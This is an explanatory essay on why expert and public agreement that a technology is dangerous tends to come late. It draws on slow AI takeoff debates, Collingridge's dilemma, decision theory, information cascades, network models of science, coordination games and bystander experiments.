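# Reaching a timely consensus that a technology poses a serious problem: why it is hard and what helps

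## What timely agreement means and when it is needed

A timely consensus is agreement that a problem is serious, reached while action can still prevent most of the harm. Governments, companies and scientific bodies seek it when a technology, a disease or an environmental change may do damage that no single person or firm can prevent. Economists, psychologists, political scientists, historians of disasters and researchers on the risks of artificial intelligence have studied why it tends to come late.

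A danger that unfolds slowly gives people time to learn from smaller versions of it, notice warning signs and agree that it is a problem. Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) argues that these advantages should make a slow AI takeoff easier to manage than a sudden one, but that most of the world's institutions wasted the same advantages with covid-19.

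In a "slow takeoff," AI transforms the economy over years, with visible intermediate stages, before the most powerful systems arrive. The researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth on record. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this definition alongside an older scale by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom, so anyone who takes Christiano's "slow" in Bostrom's sense will overestimate the time available to reach agreement.

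A government that watched only output growth could also miss most of its warning time. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI begins as a small part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, total output hardly moves until AI is close to transformative. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) raises a related worry. Production resembles a chain of tasks, and the tasks not yet automated hold back growth. But damage to a single link can do great harm, and someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system.

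### From expert agreement to action

The word "consensus" can refer to several situations, each of which can occur without the next. Experts may agree that a danger is serious. Their agreement may be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The people with the power to decide may accept the experts' view. Finally, somebody may act on it.

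Suppose ten engineers inspect a dam separately, and each concludes that it is likely to fail within a few years. If each reports in confidence to a different client, all ten agree but none of them knows it. If they instead sign a joint letter and read it aloud at a meeting of the whole town, everyone knows what the engineers think and knows that their neighbours know it too. The mayor can still believe that engineers exaggerate to win repair contracts.

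Decision-makers sometimes agree that a problem is serious and still do not act. Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, and Krakovna describes the risk as widely recognised, yet most governments did not stock up on medical supplies. Those governments may never have really accepted the warning. Krakovna added a clearer example in a later comment, Britain's response to the Alpha variant at the end of 2020. The government had already locked England down twice that year, and it was widely accepted that early lockdowns work much better than late ones. It still delayed, and Krakovna's explanation is that ministers did not want to cancel Christmas.

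The warning-response gap, the delay between a credible warning and action that matches it, can therefore arise at any of these points, and a remedy for one will do little for another. A published survey would have helped the ten engineers discover that they agreed, but it would not have helped with a government that already accepted the danger and disliked what acting would require. The stages also don't have to come in order, since a government can act on a minority's warning while most experts are still undecided.

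### The evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why agreement tends to come after the best opportunity to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, a society must know what they are while it can still change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but its effects are mostly invisible because they emerge only as people build it, spread it and rearrange their lives around it. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Firms, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology and will defend it.

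Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns ways around it. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, limiting how much a society depends on one technology, and making experts less dogmatic. For instance, a power system built from many small units is easier to change than one built from a few large ones. Most of this advice makes late agreement less damaging without making agreement come sooner. Limiting the damage may be the more realistic aim where early evidence is bound to be thin.

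Writers on AI policy now speak of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early means acting on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that acting early can also do harm, since governments may entrench measures that do not work. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel sees the problem slightly differently from Collingridge. For the panel, evidence lags behind the pace of AI development, so faster and more independent testing would help directly. Collingridge's late-stage problem was resistance from people who had come to rely on the technology, which better tests do not remove.

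*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, checks the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but far from absolute. Regulators did well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A novel factory, for example, still emits chemicals whose effects are understood. Regulators also did well where they could build caution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation, and where the risk came from scientific research rather than products already in use. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit the last description well, and arguably all three.

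Even in the successful cases, action came late. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up. As the article acknowledges, that approach works only if the damage accumulates gradually and can be reversed. The article also cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued in their work on fisheries that political pressure pushes officials towards the most optimistic reading of uncertain evidence, so fleets overfish even where the law forbids it. If they are right, more research alone will not produce timely agreement, because interested parties can exploit whatever uncertainty remains.

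### Acting without consensus

Action does not have to wait for agreement, and a simple calculation from weather forecasting shows why. Suppose someone can either pay to prepare for a storm or do nothing and suffer a loss if it comes. The best policy is to prepare whenever the probability of the storm exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss, a rule that *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, traces to Thompson in 1952. Two people who accept the same forecast can therefore be right to do opposite things. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that if the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, people whose precautions cost less than 10% of what rain would cost them should take action, and everybody else should not.

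Most precautions prevent only part of the loss, so the comparison has to be with the avoidable part. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) does this for crews who clear ice from power lines. With its illustrative figures of $50,000 to send a crew and $400,000 in avoidable loss, the ratio is one in eight, and it makes sense to send the crew long before icing is the likeliest outcome. Written generally, the rule is to act when

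probability × loss × share of loss prevented > cost of acting.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 1,000, and a precaution would halve the loss. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50, so a precaution that costs 20 is well worth buying. If ten experts all put the chance of harm at 10%, and a journalist asks each of them whether harm will occur, all ten will agree that it probably won't, even though the precaution is justified.

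The break-even probability in this example is 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. A sceptic who puts the danger at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 60% are both above that threshold, so they should support the same spending and can settle the rest of their disagreement later.

The rule so far assumes that people must act now or never, but usually they can wait, which changes the calculation. Suppose that people would know for certain after a year whether the harm is coming, and that the precaution would cost and achieve just as much then. Waiting is better in that case, because nine times out of ten the harm isn't coming and nobody has to spend anything. If delay reduces the share of the harm that people can still prevent, the advantage of waiting shrinks, and it disappears once that share falls from 50% to 32%.

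| Course of action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 |
| Spend 20 now | 70 |
| Wait for certainty, with half the loss still preventable | 52 |
| Wait for certainty, with a tenth of the loss still preventable | 92 |

It is also optimistic to assume that more evidence will bring certainty. If a test never raises a false alarm but misses half of all real dangers, a clean result lowers the probability of harm from 10% to about 5.3%. That is still above the 4% break-even point, so the precaution is worth taking whatever the test shows, and waiting for the test gains nothing. Decision-makers who ask for more evidence before acting should be able to name a result that would change their minds.

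Economists have asked whether, in general, the prospect of better science favours delay. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that consume the same possibly toxic product, some of which lingers and adds to later damage. In one society, research will later reveal more about how harmful the product is. That society has a reason to wait and adapt once it knows more ("learn then act"). It also has a reason to cut back early, because waiting would leave a larger stock of the product when the results arrive ("act then learn"). Which reason is stronger depends on attitudes to risk. In their model, expected research justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, is more than twice as strong as ordinary risk aversion. For a utility function *v*, the condition is −*v*‴/*v*″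 > 2(−*v*″/*v*′). Gollier, Jullien and Treich call this condition restrictive but plausible.

The result only partly fits the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Gollier and colleagues discuss, forbids governments to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The simple rule supports this, since it doesn't require certainty either. But the declaration covers only cost-effective measures, and it gives no method for working out which measures qualify when more information is on its way. Irreversibility can also be a reason to act or to wait, because pollution may be permanent, but money spent on equipment to control it may be impossible to recover.

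Precautions can do harm as well as cost money. If the 20-unit precaution also causes damage worth 40, its cost and damage total 60, more than the expected benefit of 50, so doing nothing becomes the better choice. The 2011 evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant is a real example of a precaution that did harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths from radiation at about zero and the deaths from the disruption of evacuating at roughly fifty, mostly among ill and elderly people. These figures aren't enough to conclude that the evacuation was a mistake, since exposures were low partly because people had left.

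These sums also help show when agreement is needed. When a precaution does little harm, the break-even probability is low, and people with very different fears can support it. Adding the 40 units of damage raises break-even from 4% to 12%. The sceptic at 5% now opposes the precaution while the colleague at 60% still supports it, so one has to persuade or outvote the other. Agreement also matters when a measure works only if many parties join in. A hospital can decide alone to buy masks, but it cannot close a border or hold back a competitor's product. Krakovna expects a slow takeoff to depend on this kind of large-scale coordination, and notes that people who act before there is a consensus risk appearing to have panicked.

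### Missed warnings and false alarms

A missed warning is a credible warning that people don't adequately act on before the harm arrives. A false alarm is a warning that leads them to take costly action against a danger that wasn't real. In the worked example, a false alarm wastes 20 and a missed warning forgoes a net saving of 480, so a sensible policy accepts many false alarms to avoid one miss. At the break-even probability of 4%, 24 out of 25 precautions turn out to have been unnecessary, and anyone who judges them only by their outcomes will think most were mistakes. There is still a limit to how many false alarms a policy should accept, because each one may make people less likely to believe the next warning, an effect the calculation above leaves out.

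The evidence on these errors is uneven. Theorists can use formal models to prove that sensible people may agree late or settle on the wrong answer, but the proofs don't show how often this happens. Experimenters can isolate a cause, though usually among strangers playing for small stakes. Statistical studies of voters and the media cover real decisions but support weaker claims about cause. Historians can follow a warning to its outcome, but disasters are better documented than dangers that somebody quietly averted, so a collection of famous cases probably exaggerates how often warnings fail. The dates for early 2020 are precise enough to measure delays in days. Surveys of AI experts record what they believe, but the majority can be wrong. Nobody yet knows how the largest dangers from AI will turn out, so researchers cannot tell whether most of the warnings made up to December 2026 were true.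 They can check whether companies and governments kept their promises to act when particular signs appeared.

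## Formal models of why agreement comes late or settles on the wrong answer

Theorists usually start with an ideal case in which people cannot keep disagreeing, then ask which departures from it cause delay or error. The results show what can happen but not how often it happens, because the theorist chooses the assumptions and real groups may not fit them.

### Why disagreement should end in theory

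The game theorist Robert Aumann described the ideal case in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people have the same prior, meaning that they would give an event the same probability if they had the same information. Each then sees some private evidence and forms a new probability, called a posterior. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

Suppose two people have no idea how a coin is weighted, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

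If each of them had tossed the coin four times, one getting three heads and the other three tails, their posteriors would again be 2/3 and 1/3. But someone who doesn't know how many times the other person tossed the coin can't tell how much evidence the other's number is based on, and may reasonably give more weight to their own. So exchanging numbers once might not be enough for them to agree.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two people with a common prior who keep announcing and revising their probabilities will agree after a finite number of steps, provided that each can distinguish only finitely many situations. An example Aumann used for a different purpose shows how this works. A machine is in one of four equally likely states, and it is dangerous in states 1 and 4. Ann's instrument shows whether the state is among the first two or the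 last two. Ben's shows only whether it is state 4. The true state is 1, so Ann puts the chance of danger at 1/2, and Ben, who can rule out only state 4, puts it at 1/3.

Ann can work out Ben's estimate, since she too has ruled out state 4. Ben knows Ann's estimate, because it would be 1/2 whatever her instrument showed. They can still disagree because the estimates are not yet common knowledge. Ben cannot rule out state 3, in which case Ann would not know his estimate.

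Now Ben announces his 1/3, which tells Ann that the state is not 4. She already knew that, so she repeats her 1/2. If her instrument had pointed to states 3 and 4, she would now be sure of state 3 and her estimate would have dropped to zero. Ben therefore concludes that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2. They now agree, although Ann never changed her estimate. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before agreeing, so a debate that looks deadlocked may still be making progress.

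People can also agree without using all their evidence. Suppose a plant is dangerous only if two hidden coins show the same face, and each of two inspectors sees one coin. Both put the chance of danger at 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known for certain whether the plant was dangerous. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their setting, but they are a reason for experts to share evidence as well as estimates.

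Real disputes rarely meet the theorem's conditions. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people should differ only because they have different information, but Aumann conceded that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities". A new technology provides little data to override people's initial beliefs. People may also start with different views of how reliable the evidence is. If one person trusts a safety inspectorate and another thinks it passes everything, a clean report will reassure only the first, and a hundred more may not persuade the second. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann in conversation that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant, which seems a bigger problem when they are judging the risk of a disaster than when they are judging a coin toss.

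The theorem also requires people to believe what others tell them. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". That summary is of little use to listeners who suspect the speaker of exaggerating to win funding or playing down a risk to protect sales. Most people with a view about a danger have never exchanged estimates with those who disagree, let alone continued exchanging them until the estimates were common knowledge.

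### How copying stops a group from learning

People can often see what others do but not why. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that a group in this position can stop learning almost at once, even if everyone in it reasons correctly.

Their model can describe a precaution against a danger that is as likely to be real as not. People decide one after another whether to take the precaution. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which is right two times in three, and can see what everyone before them chose. Suppose the danger is real, so taking the precaution is the right choice.

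The first person follows their own evidence and is right with probability 2/3. The second person can infer the first person's evidence from that choice. If their own evidence agrees with it, they choose the same. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss a coin. This gives three possible results after two people:

| First two choices | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
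| Both right | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
| One of each | the remainder | 2/9 |

If the first two people agree, the third will copy them, even if the third person's own evidence points the other way. Two matching choices are 2.5 times as likely to be right as wrong, while one person's private evidence is only twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds still favour following the others by 5 to 4. The fourth person realises that the third would have copied regardless, so they learn nothing from the third choice and face the same decision, as does everyone after them. This run of people copying earlier choices and ignoring their own evidence is called an information cascade.

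If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third person starts afresh. Each such pair has a 7/9 chance of starting a cascade and a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one, so about 29% of cascades end on the wrong answer. One person deciding alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a million people deciding in turn do hardly better than one. If 101 people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand tries. Cascades also start quickly, with only about a 1 in 1,800 chance that one has not begun after ten people.

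Everyone in the line has chosen sensibly. Someone who went against the crowd would be slightly more likely to be wrong, and the benefit would go to the people behind them, who would learn something new.

A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on the evidence of about two people, no matter how many have joined it. Suppose an agency publishes a report that contradicts the crowd. With the numbers above, if such reports are right more than five times in nine, anyone whose private evidence agrees with the report will now follow that evidence. People's choices then reveal their private evidence again, and the group resumes learning. One visible dissenter can have the same effect if others believe the dissenter is relying on independent evidence. In this model, a rational person would dissent only if their evidence were right more than five times in seven, so the dissenter has to be somewhat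 better informed than everyone else or willing to make the choice that is less likely to be right.

Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public evidence helps when private evidence is right three times in four. Without any public evidence, the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public release per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%. Because cascades are fragile, a single reassuring but mistaken report may also be enough to make people abandon a correct alarm. Publishing weak evidence before a cascade begins can make the first choices less informative to everyone who follows, and Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted that health authorities should rush to publish sketchy findings.

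It helps if people commit to a choice before they see what others chose. If the first eleven people in the example decide in private and then reveal their choices together, the majority is wrong 12% of the time instead of 29%. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) examines more generally who should observe whom. The best arrangement depends on what kind of information people have, so adding connections can help or hurt. In one simple case, the last person to decide does best in a star network, where that person sees everyone else's choice and the others see no one's.

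Cascades also depend on people having only a few options to choose from. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, the group generally finds the right one, because small differences in what people do reveal what they know. This is a good reason to ask experts for probabilities. If ten experts all say that a disaster "probably won't happen", their answers don't show whether they reached that view independently or copied each other.

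People in the information cascade model do not care about fitting in. Experimenters have since tested cascades in the laboratory, but outside it, it is hard to tell whether people copy others to fit in or to learn from them. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor simulate scientists who prefer to act as their neighbours do. Some communities split permanently into camps with opposing beliefs, and conformity generally makes an accurate consensus less likely. Unlike an information cascade, pressure to conform gets stronger as more people join in. One good report might break a cascade but make no difference to a group whose members fear standing out.

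### Whether researchers can share too much

Cascades arise because people see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found that sharing all the evidence, which seems the obvious remedy, can also go wrong.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers are deciding between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both experiments happen to come out slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening (0.4 × 0.4). When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, so all four now work on the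 old treatment. That work reveals nothing about the new treatment, so they never discover their mistake.

If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other experiment, their estimate would have been about 0.56. They would have run another trial, and the group might have recovered.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each case 10,000 times. In some groups, the researchers formed a ring and each heard only from their two neighbours, while in others everyone heard from everyone. The well-connected groups agreed much faster but were more likely to settle on the worse treatment. He found the same trade-off when he tested every possible network of up to six people. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results influences only the researchers nearby, and somebody elsewhere keeps testing the treatment they abandoned.

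Zollman's 2010 follow-up traced the benefit to differences of opinion that last for a while and then disappear. Either stubbornness or isolation among researchers can sustain these differences, but researchers who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree. Philosophers often illustrate the danger of agreeing too soon with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and for decades most researchers ignored the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers. However, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) questions whether Palmer's study was the main reason researchers abandoned the theory.

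*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with many more settings and found that the trade-off holds under much narrower conditions than Zollman thought. Zollman had assumed that the new treatment works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage falls below two percentage points once the new treatment works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. The advantage survives only when there are few researchers, small samples and nearly equal options; otherwise, less communication just slows learning.

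Having fewer connections between researchers can greatly delay agreement. In groups of 100 researchers, with treatments as similar as Zollman's, the fully connected network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the fully connected groups took 20 rounds on average, while the rings took 1,977. The ring's extra accuracy doesn't help if the danger will arrive before round 100.

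Still, the first evidence about a new danger often comes from a few researchers with small samples and subtle effects, the conditions under which Zollman's result holds. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that it is better for some researchers to keep testing an unpopular theory, and for the field to demand more data before dropping one, than for anyone to withhold results. In their 2016 preprint they went further, calling reduced connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version they are more careful, and say that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model.

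Recent work has found other ways in which communication can hurt. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) uses an identity called the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − spread of their estimates.

Suppose the true figure is 100 and two forecasters guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, an error of 5. After talking, they move to 110 and 120. Both are now closer to the truth and to each other, but their average is 115, an error of 15. A decision-maker who relies on the average is worse off, even though the forecasters appear to be reaching a consensus.

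Connections can also discourage people from finding out the facts themselves. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) models voters who choose how much effort to put into this. When voters are better connected, each has more friends who might tell them the truth, so each investigates less, and each friend is then less likely to know anything. More connections can therefore raise or lower the share of voters who learn the truth, depending on the assumptions.

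### How genuine studies can mislead

In the models so far, everyone wants to find the right answer. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) added an interested party that does not. They based the model on the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the harms of smoking, and asked whether such a party could mislead policymakers without faking any results.

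As in Zollman's model, scientists test an uncertain option that is slightly better than the familiar one. Policymakers do no research, start out sceptical, and hear directly from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every study and passes on only those that happen to favour the worse option. The policymakers update their beliefs correctly on everything they receive, treating it as an ordinary sample of the evidence. In many of the simulations, the scientists came to agree on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

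A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 20 scientists each run a study of ten trials per round on an option that works 55% of the time, and policymakers want to know whether its success rate is 55% or 45%. By chance, about 26% of the studies will record fewer than five successes, giving the propagandist roughly five misleading studies per round. An average study multiplies the odds that the rate is 55% by about 1.2, but an average misleading one cuts them almost in half. A policymaker would have to hear directly from about 16 of the 20 scientists to cancel out the propagandist's five studies.

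Weatherall and colleagues list four conditions that make this kind of deception easy:

- The two options differ only slightly, so more studies point the wrong way by chance.
- Each study is small. With 100 trials instead of ten, the share of misleading studies in the example falls from 26% to about 13%, and with 1,000 trials it is below 0.1%.
- Many scientists are working on the problem, which gives the propagandist more studies to choose from.
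- Policymakers listen to only a few scientists.

A growing field makes the truth clearer only to people who see all the results. A policymaker who has time to consult only three scientists gains nothing when the field expands from 20 scientists to 200, while the propagandist gets about ten times as many results to draw on.

The propagandist can also pay for new studies and publish only the convenient ones. This works best with many tiny studies. With enough money for 1,000 trials, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the failures. A single large study would probably support the truth, so the propagandist would have to withhold it. But when the field is large and the problem is hard, selecting other people's studies is often more effective than producing new ones. It is also cheaper and harder to detect.

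Journalists can cause a milder version of the problem without meaning to. In another set of simulations, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who shared one result from each side every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the reporter picked two results at random, and the balanced coverage never made their beliefs more accurate.

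Letting scientists disagree for longer may help them avoid a mistake, but it also gives a propagandist more time. Weatherall and colleagues found that when studies were small and the options were nearly equally good, policymakers did better if the scientists were well connected and settled the question quickly. When the evidence was stronger, a slower debate helped policymakers because they had longer to learn from it.

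The model may overstate the danger because its policymakers never suspect that anyone has filtered the evidence. Real policymakers can discount what a lobbyist sends them, although it is hard to tell who deserves suspicion when the lobbyist is also a qualified scientist. However, in the simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), people who discounted evidence from their neighbours took longer to reach the truth. Running larger studies or combining small ones before publication seems a safer remedy, because both leave a propagandist fewer results to pick from.

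Weatherall and colleagues say their model shows what could "potentially" happen, which they consider stronger than showing what is merely possible. They rely on historians for evidence that the industry behaved this way. Even together, the model and the history can't show how much of the delay in regulating tobacco was due to selective evidence and how much to other causes, such as political donations or the popularity of smoking.

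### Why shared worry may produce no action

Even a group that has reached the right answer may do nothing if each member will act only when enough others do. For example, in a small game, ten companies sell the same product, and each has privately concluded that it is dangerous. If at least eight withdraw it together, each company that withdraws gains 4. If fewer than eight withdraw it, each company that withdraws loses 6 because its customers go to its rivals. A company that keeps selling gets 0.

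If *q* is the chance that at least seven others will withdraw, a company should join them when

4*q* − 6(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means when *q* is above 60%. The game has two stable outcomes. If everyone expects the others to withdraw, all ten do. If everyone expects the others to carry on, all ten carry on.

Suppose each company thinks there is only an even chance that enough of the others share its concern. Then *q* is at most 50%, and all ten keep selling a product they all believe is dangerous. Each sees its nine rivals still selling and may conclude that they aren't worried, even though a worried company that expects no others to join it would also keep selling. This misreading is called pluralistic ignorance, in which people who are privately worried take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

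A confidential survey might not help. If a researcher writes privately to each company to say that all ten believe the product is dangerous, every company learns this, but none knows whether the others received a letter too. A company that thinks there is at least a 40% chance that too few of them did should expect the others to carry on as before, and so it carries on too. A second private letter, confirming that everyone received the first, leaves the same doubt about who received the second. If that much doubt remains after each round, no number of private letters will be enough.

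Announcing the result at a meeting that all ten companies attend removes the doubt, as reading the engineers' letter to the whole town did in the dam example. With these payoffs, though, it is enough for each company to be more than 60% sure that the others are worried, more than 60% sure that the others are equally sure of one another, and so on.

Common knowledge of the danger makes a joint withdrawal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Even after the meeting, a company that expects the others to stay in the market should stay too, so the companies also need a reason to expect one another to withdraw, such as an agreed date or a regulator's order. The game also assumes that no company would profit by staying in the market while the rest withdrew. If one would, the companies could agree about the danger and still need someone to enforce the withdrawal.

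Protecting first movers from losses can reduce the need for common knowledge. If an insurer or a government promised to cover most of a company's loss from a failed withdrawal, cutting it from 6 to 1, the company would need to be only 20% sure that enough others would join. Ten worried companies that each saw a 50% chance of enough others joining could then sensibly withdraw without meeting first.

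## Experiments on groups facing danger and on hearing that experts agree

In the example of the ten companies, each company took its rivals' behaviour as a sign that the rivals weren't worried. In 1968 the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment that tested whether people make the same mistake about a danger in front of them.

### A room filling with smoke

Latané and Darley asked students to sit in a room and fill in a questionnaire. Artificial smoke soon began to pour through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched whether anyone would report it, and stopped after six minutes if nobody had. By then the smoke was thick enough to make people cough.

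Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors told to stay calm, and the rest sat in groups of three real participants.

| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 75% of participants |
| One participant and two calm actors | 10% of participants |
| Three real participants | At least one person in 38% of groups |

Nobody had told the people in the groups of three to stay calm. Only three of the 24 people in these groups ever reported the smoke, and only one did so in the first four minutes. A group of three was about half as likely to report it as a person alone. If each member had been as likely to act as someone alone, and had decided independently, at least one person would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

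There were only eight such groups, so the 38% is a rough estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is far below 98%.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person was unsure what the smoke was and glanced at the others to find out, while trying to look calm, so all three seemed unworried. Most participants who stayed in the room said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. Someone alone typically noticed it within five seconds, but the first person in a group took about 20, perhaps because people avoid looking around a room when they might seem to be staring.

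The result with the actors is weaker evidence of a mistake than the result with groups of three real participants. Someone sitting beside two calm people has some reason to think they know what the smoke is, just as a person in an information cascade has some reason to follow the people ahead. In the groups of real participants, nobody knew anything that could justify staying calm.

People in groups may also do nothing because they assume that somebody else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, treats this as separate from the inhibiting effect of seeing others do nothing. An earlier experiment by Darley and Latané isolated it fairly well, because participants couldn't see any other listeners and so couldn't be influenced by their apparent calm. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like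 an epileptic seizure. Those who thought that four other people could also hear it were much less likely to help than those who thought they were the only one, and took more than three times as long to react. Giving one person the job of responding deals with diffusion of responsibility, but that person may still see that others are calm and decide that nothing is wrong.

### When the danger is plain

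*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results, from more than 7,700 participants, on whether bystanders help in an emergency. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, much less than the smoke experiment suggests. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when the other bystanders were real participants rather than passive actors, and when they were not strangers. The paper suggests that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so they have less need to look to others to understand what is happening.

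In one of Fischer's own experiments, a man became violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with another bystander. The British Psychological Society reported that when the man was large and brutal, which made the threat obvious, the figures were 44% and 40%, so the presence of another bystander made almost no difference.

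Street camera footage shows a similar pattern in real violence, which experimenters can't ethically create. *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* covers 80 conflicts and finds that bystanders were 19 times more likely to step in when there was danger than when there was none. More severe danger did not make them any more likely to step in. According to a summary from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers counted aggressive gestures as low danger, punches and kicks as medium, and weapons as high. People seem to need a clear sign that something is wrong before they act, but once they have one, a more serious sign makes little difference.

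*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020), a larger study of camera footage, examined 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 90.9% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether individuals help less in company, though many people take their finding as a refutation of Latané and Darley. The conflicts they studied had about 16 bystanders on average. In the smoke experiment, three of the 24 people in the groups of three acted, or 12.5%. If each of 16 bystanders had a 12.5% chance of helping and decided independently, at least one would help 88% of the time. The high rate of help on the street is therefore compatible with strong reluctance in each person. The footage came from nightlife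 and business districts and had no sound, so the researchers could not count bystanders who only spoke.

A large group helps when one person's action is enough. A single student could have reported the smoke for everyone, and one determined passer-by can often separate two drunks. But none of the ten companies could do much if it alone withdrew its product.

The early signs of danger from a new technology are probably ambiguous, more like smoke from a vent than a fight in the street. People in real evacuations face the same ambiguity. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on fires, describes studies of cinema evacuations in which participants held back because others did not move. It also cites evidence, from only one study, that experts rely less than untrained people on what others appear to think.

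### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

In 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a lesson about AI from the smoke experiment. He pointed out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Yet people who would sit and watch the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. He argued that the alarm makes it socially safe to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody worries about looking foolish.

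Yudkowsky argued that nothing would play this role for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, until somebody had built it. He expected signs, but thought people would be able to explain each of them away. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, more impressive because its methods looked more general, but he accepted that others could argue that Go had also just been easier than expected.

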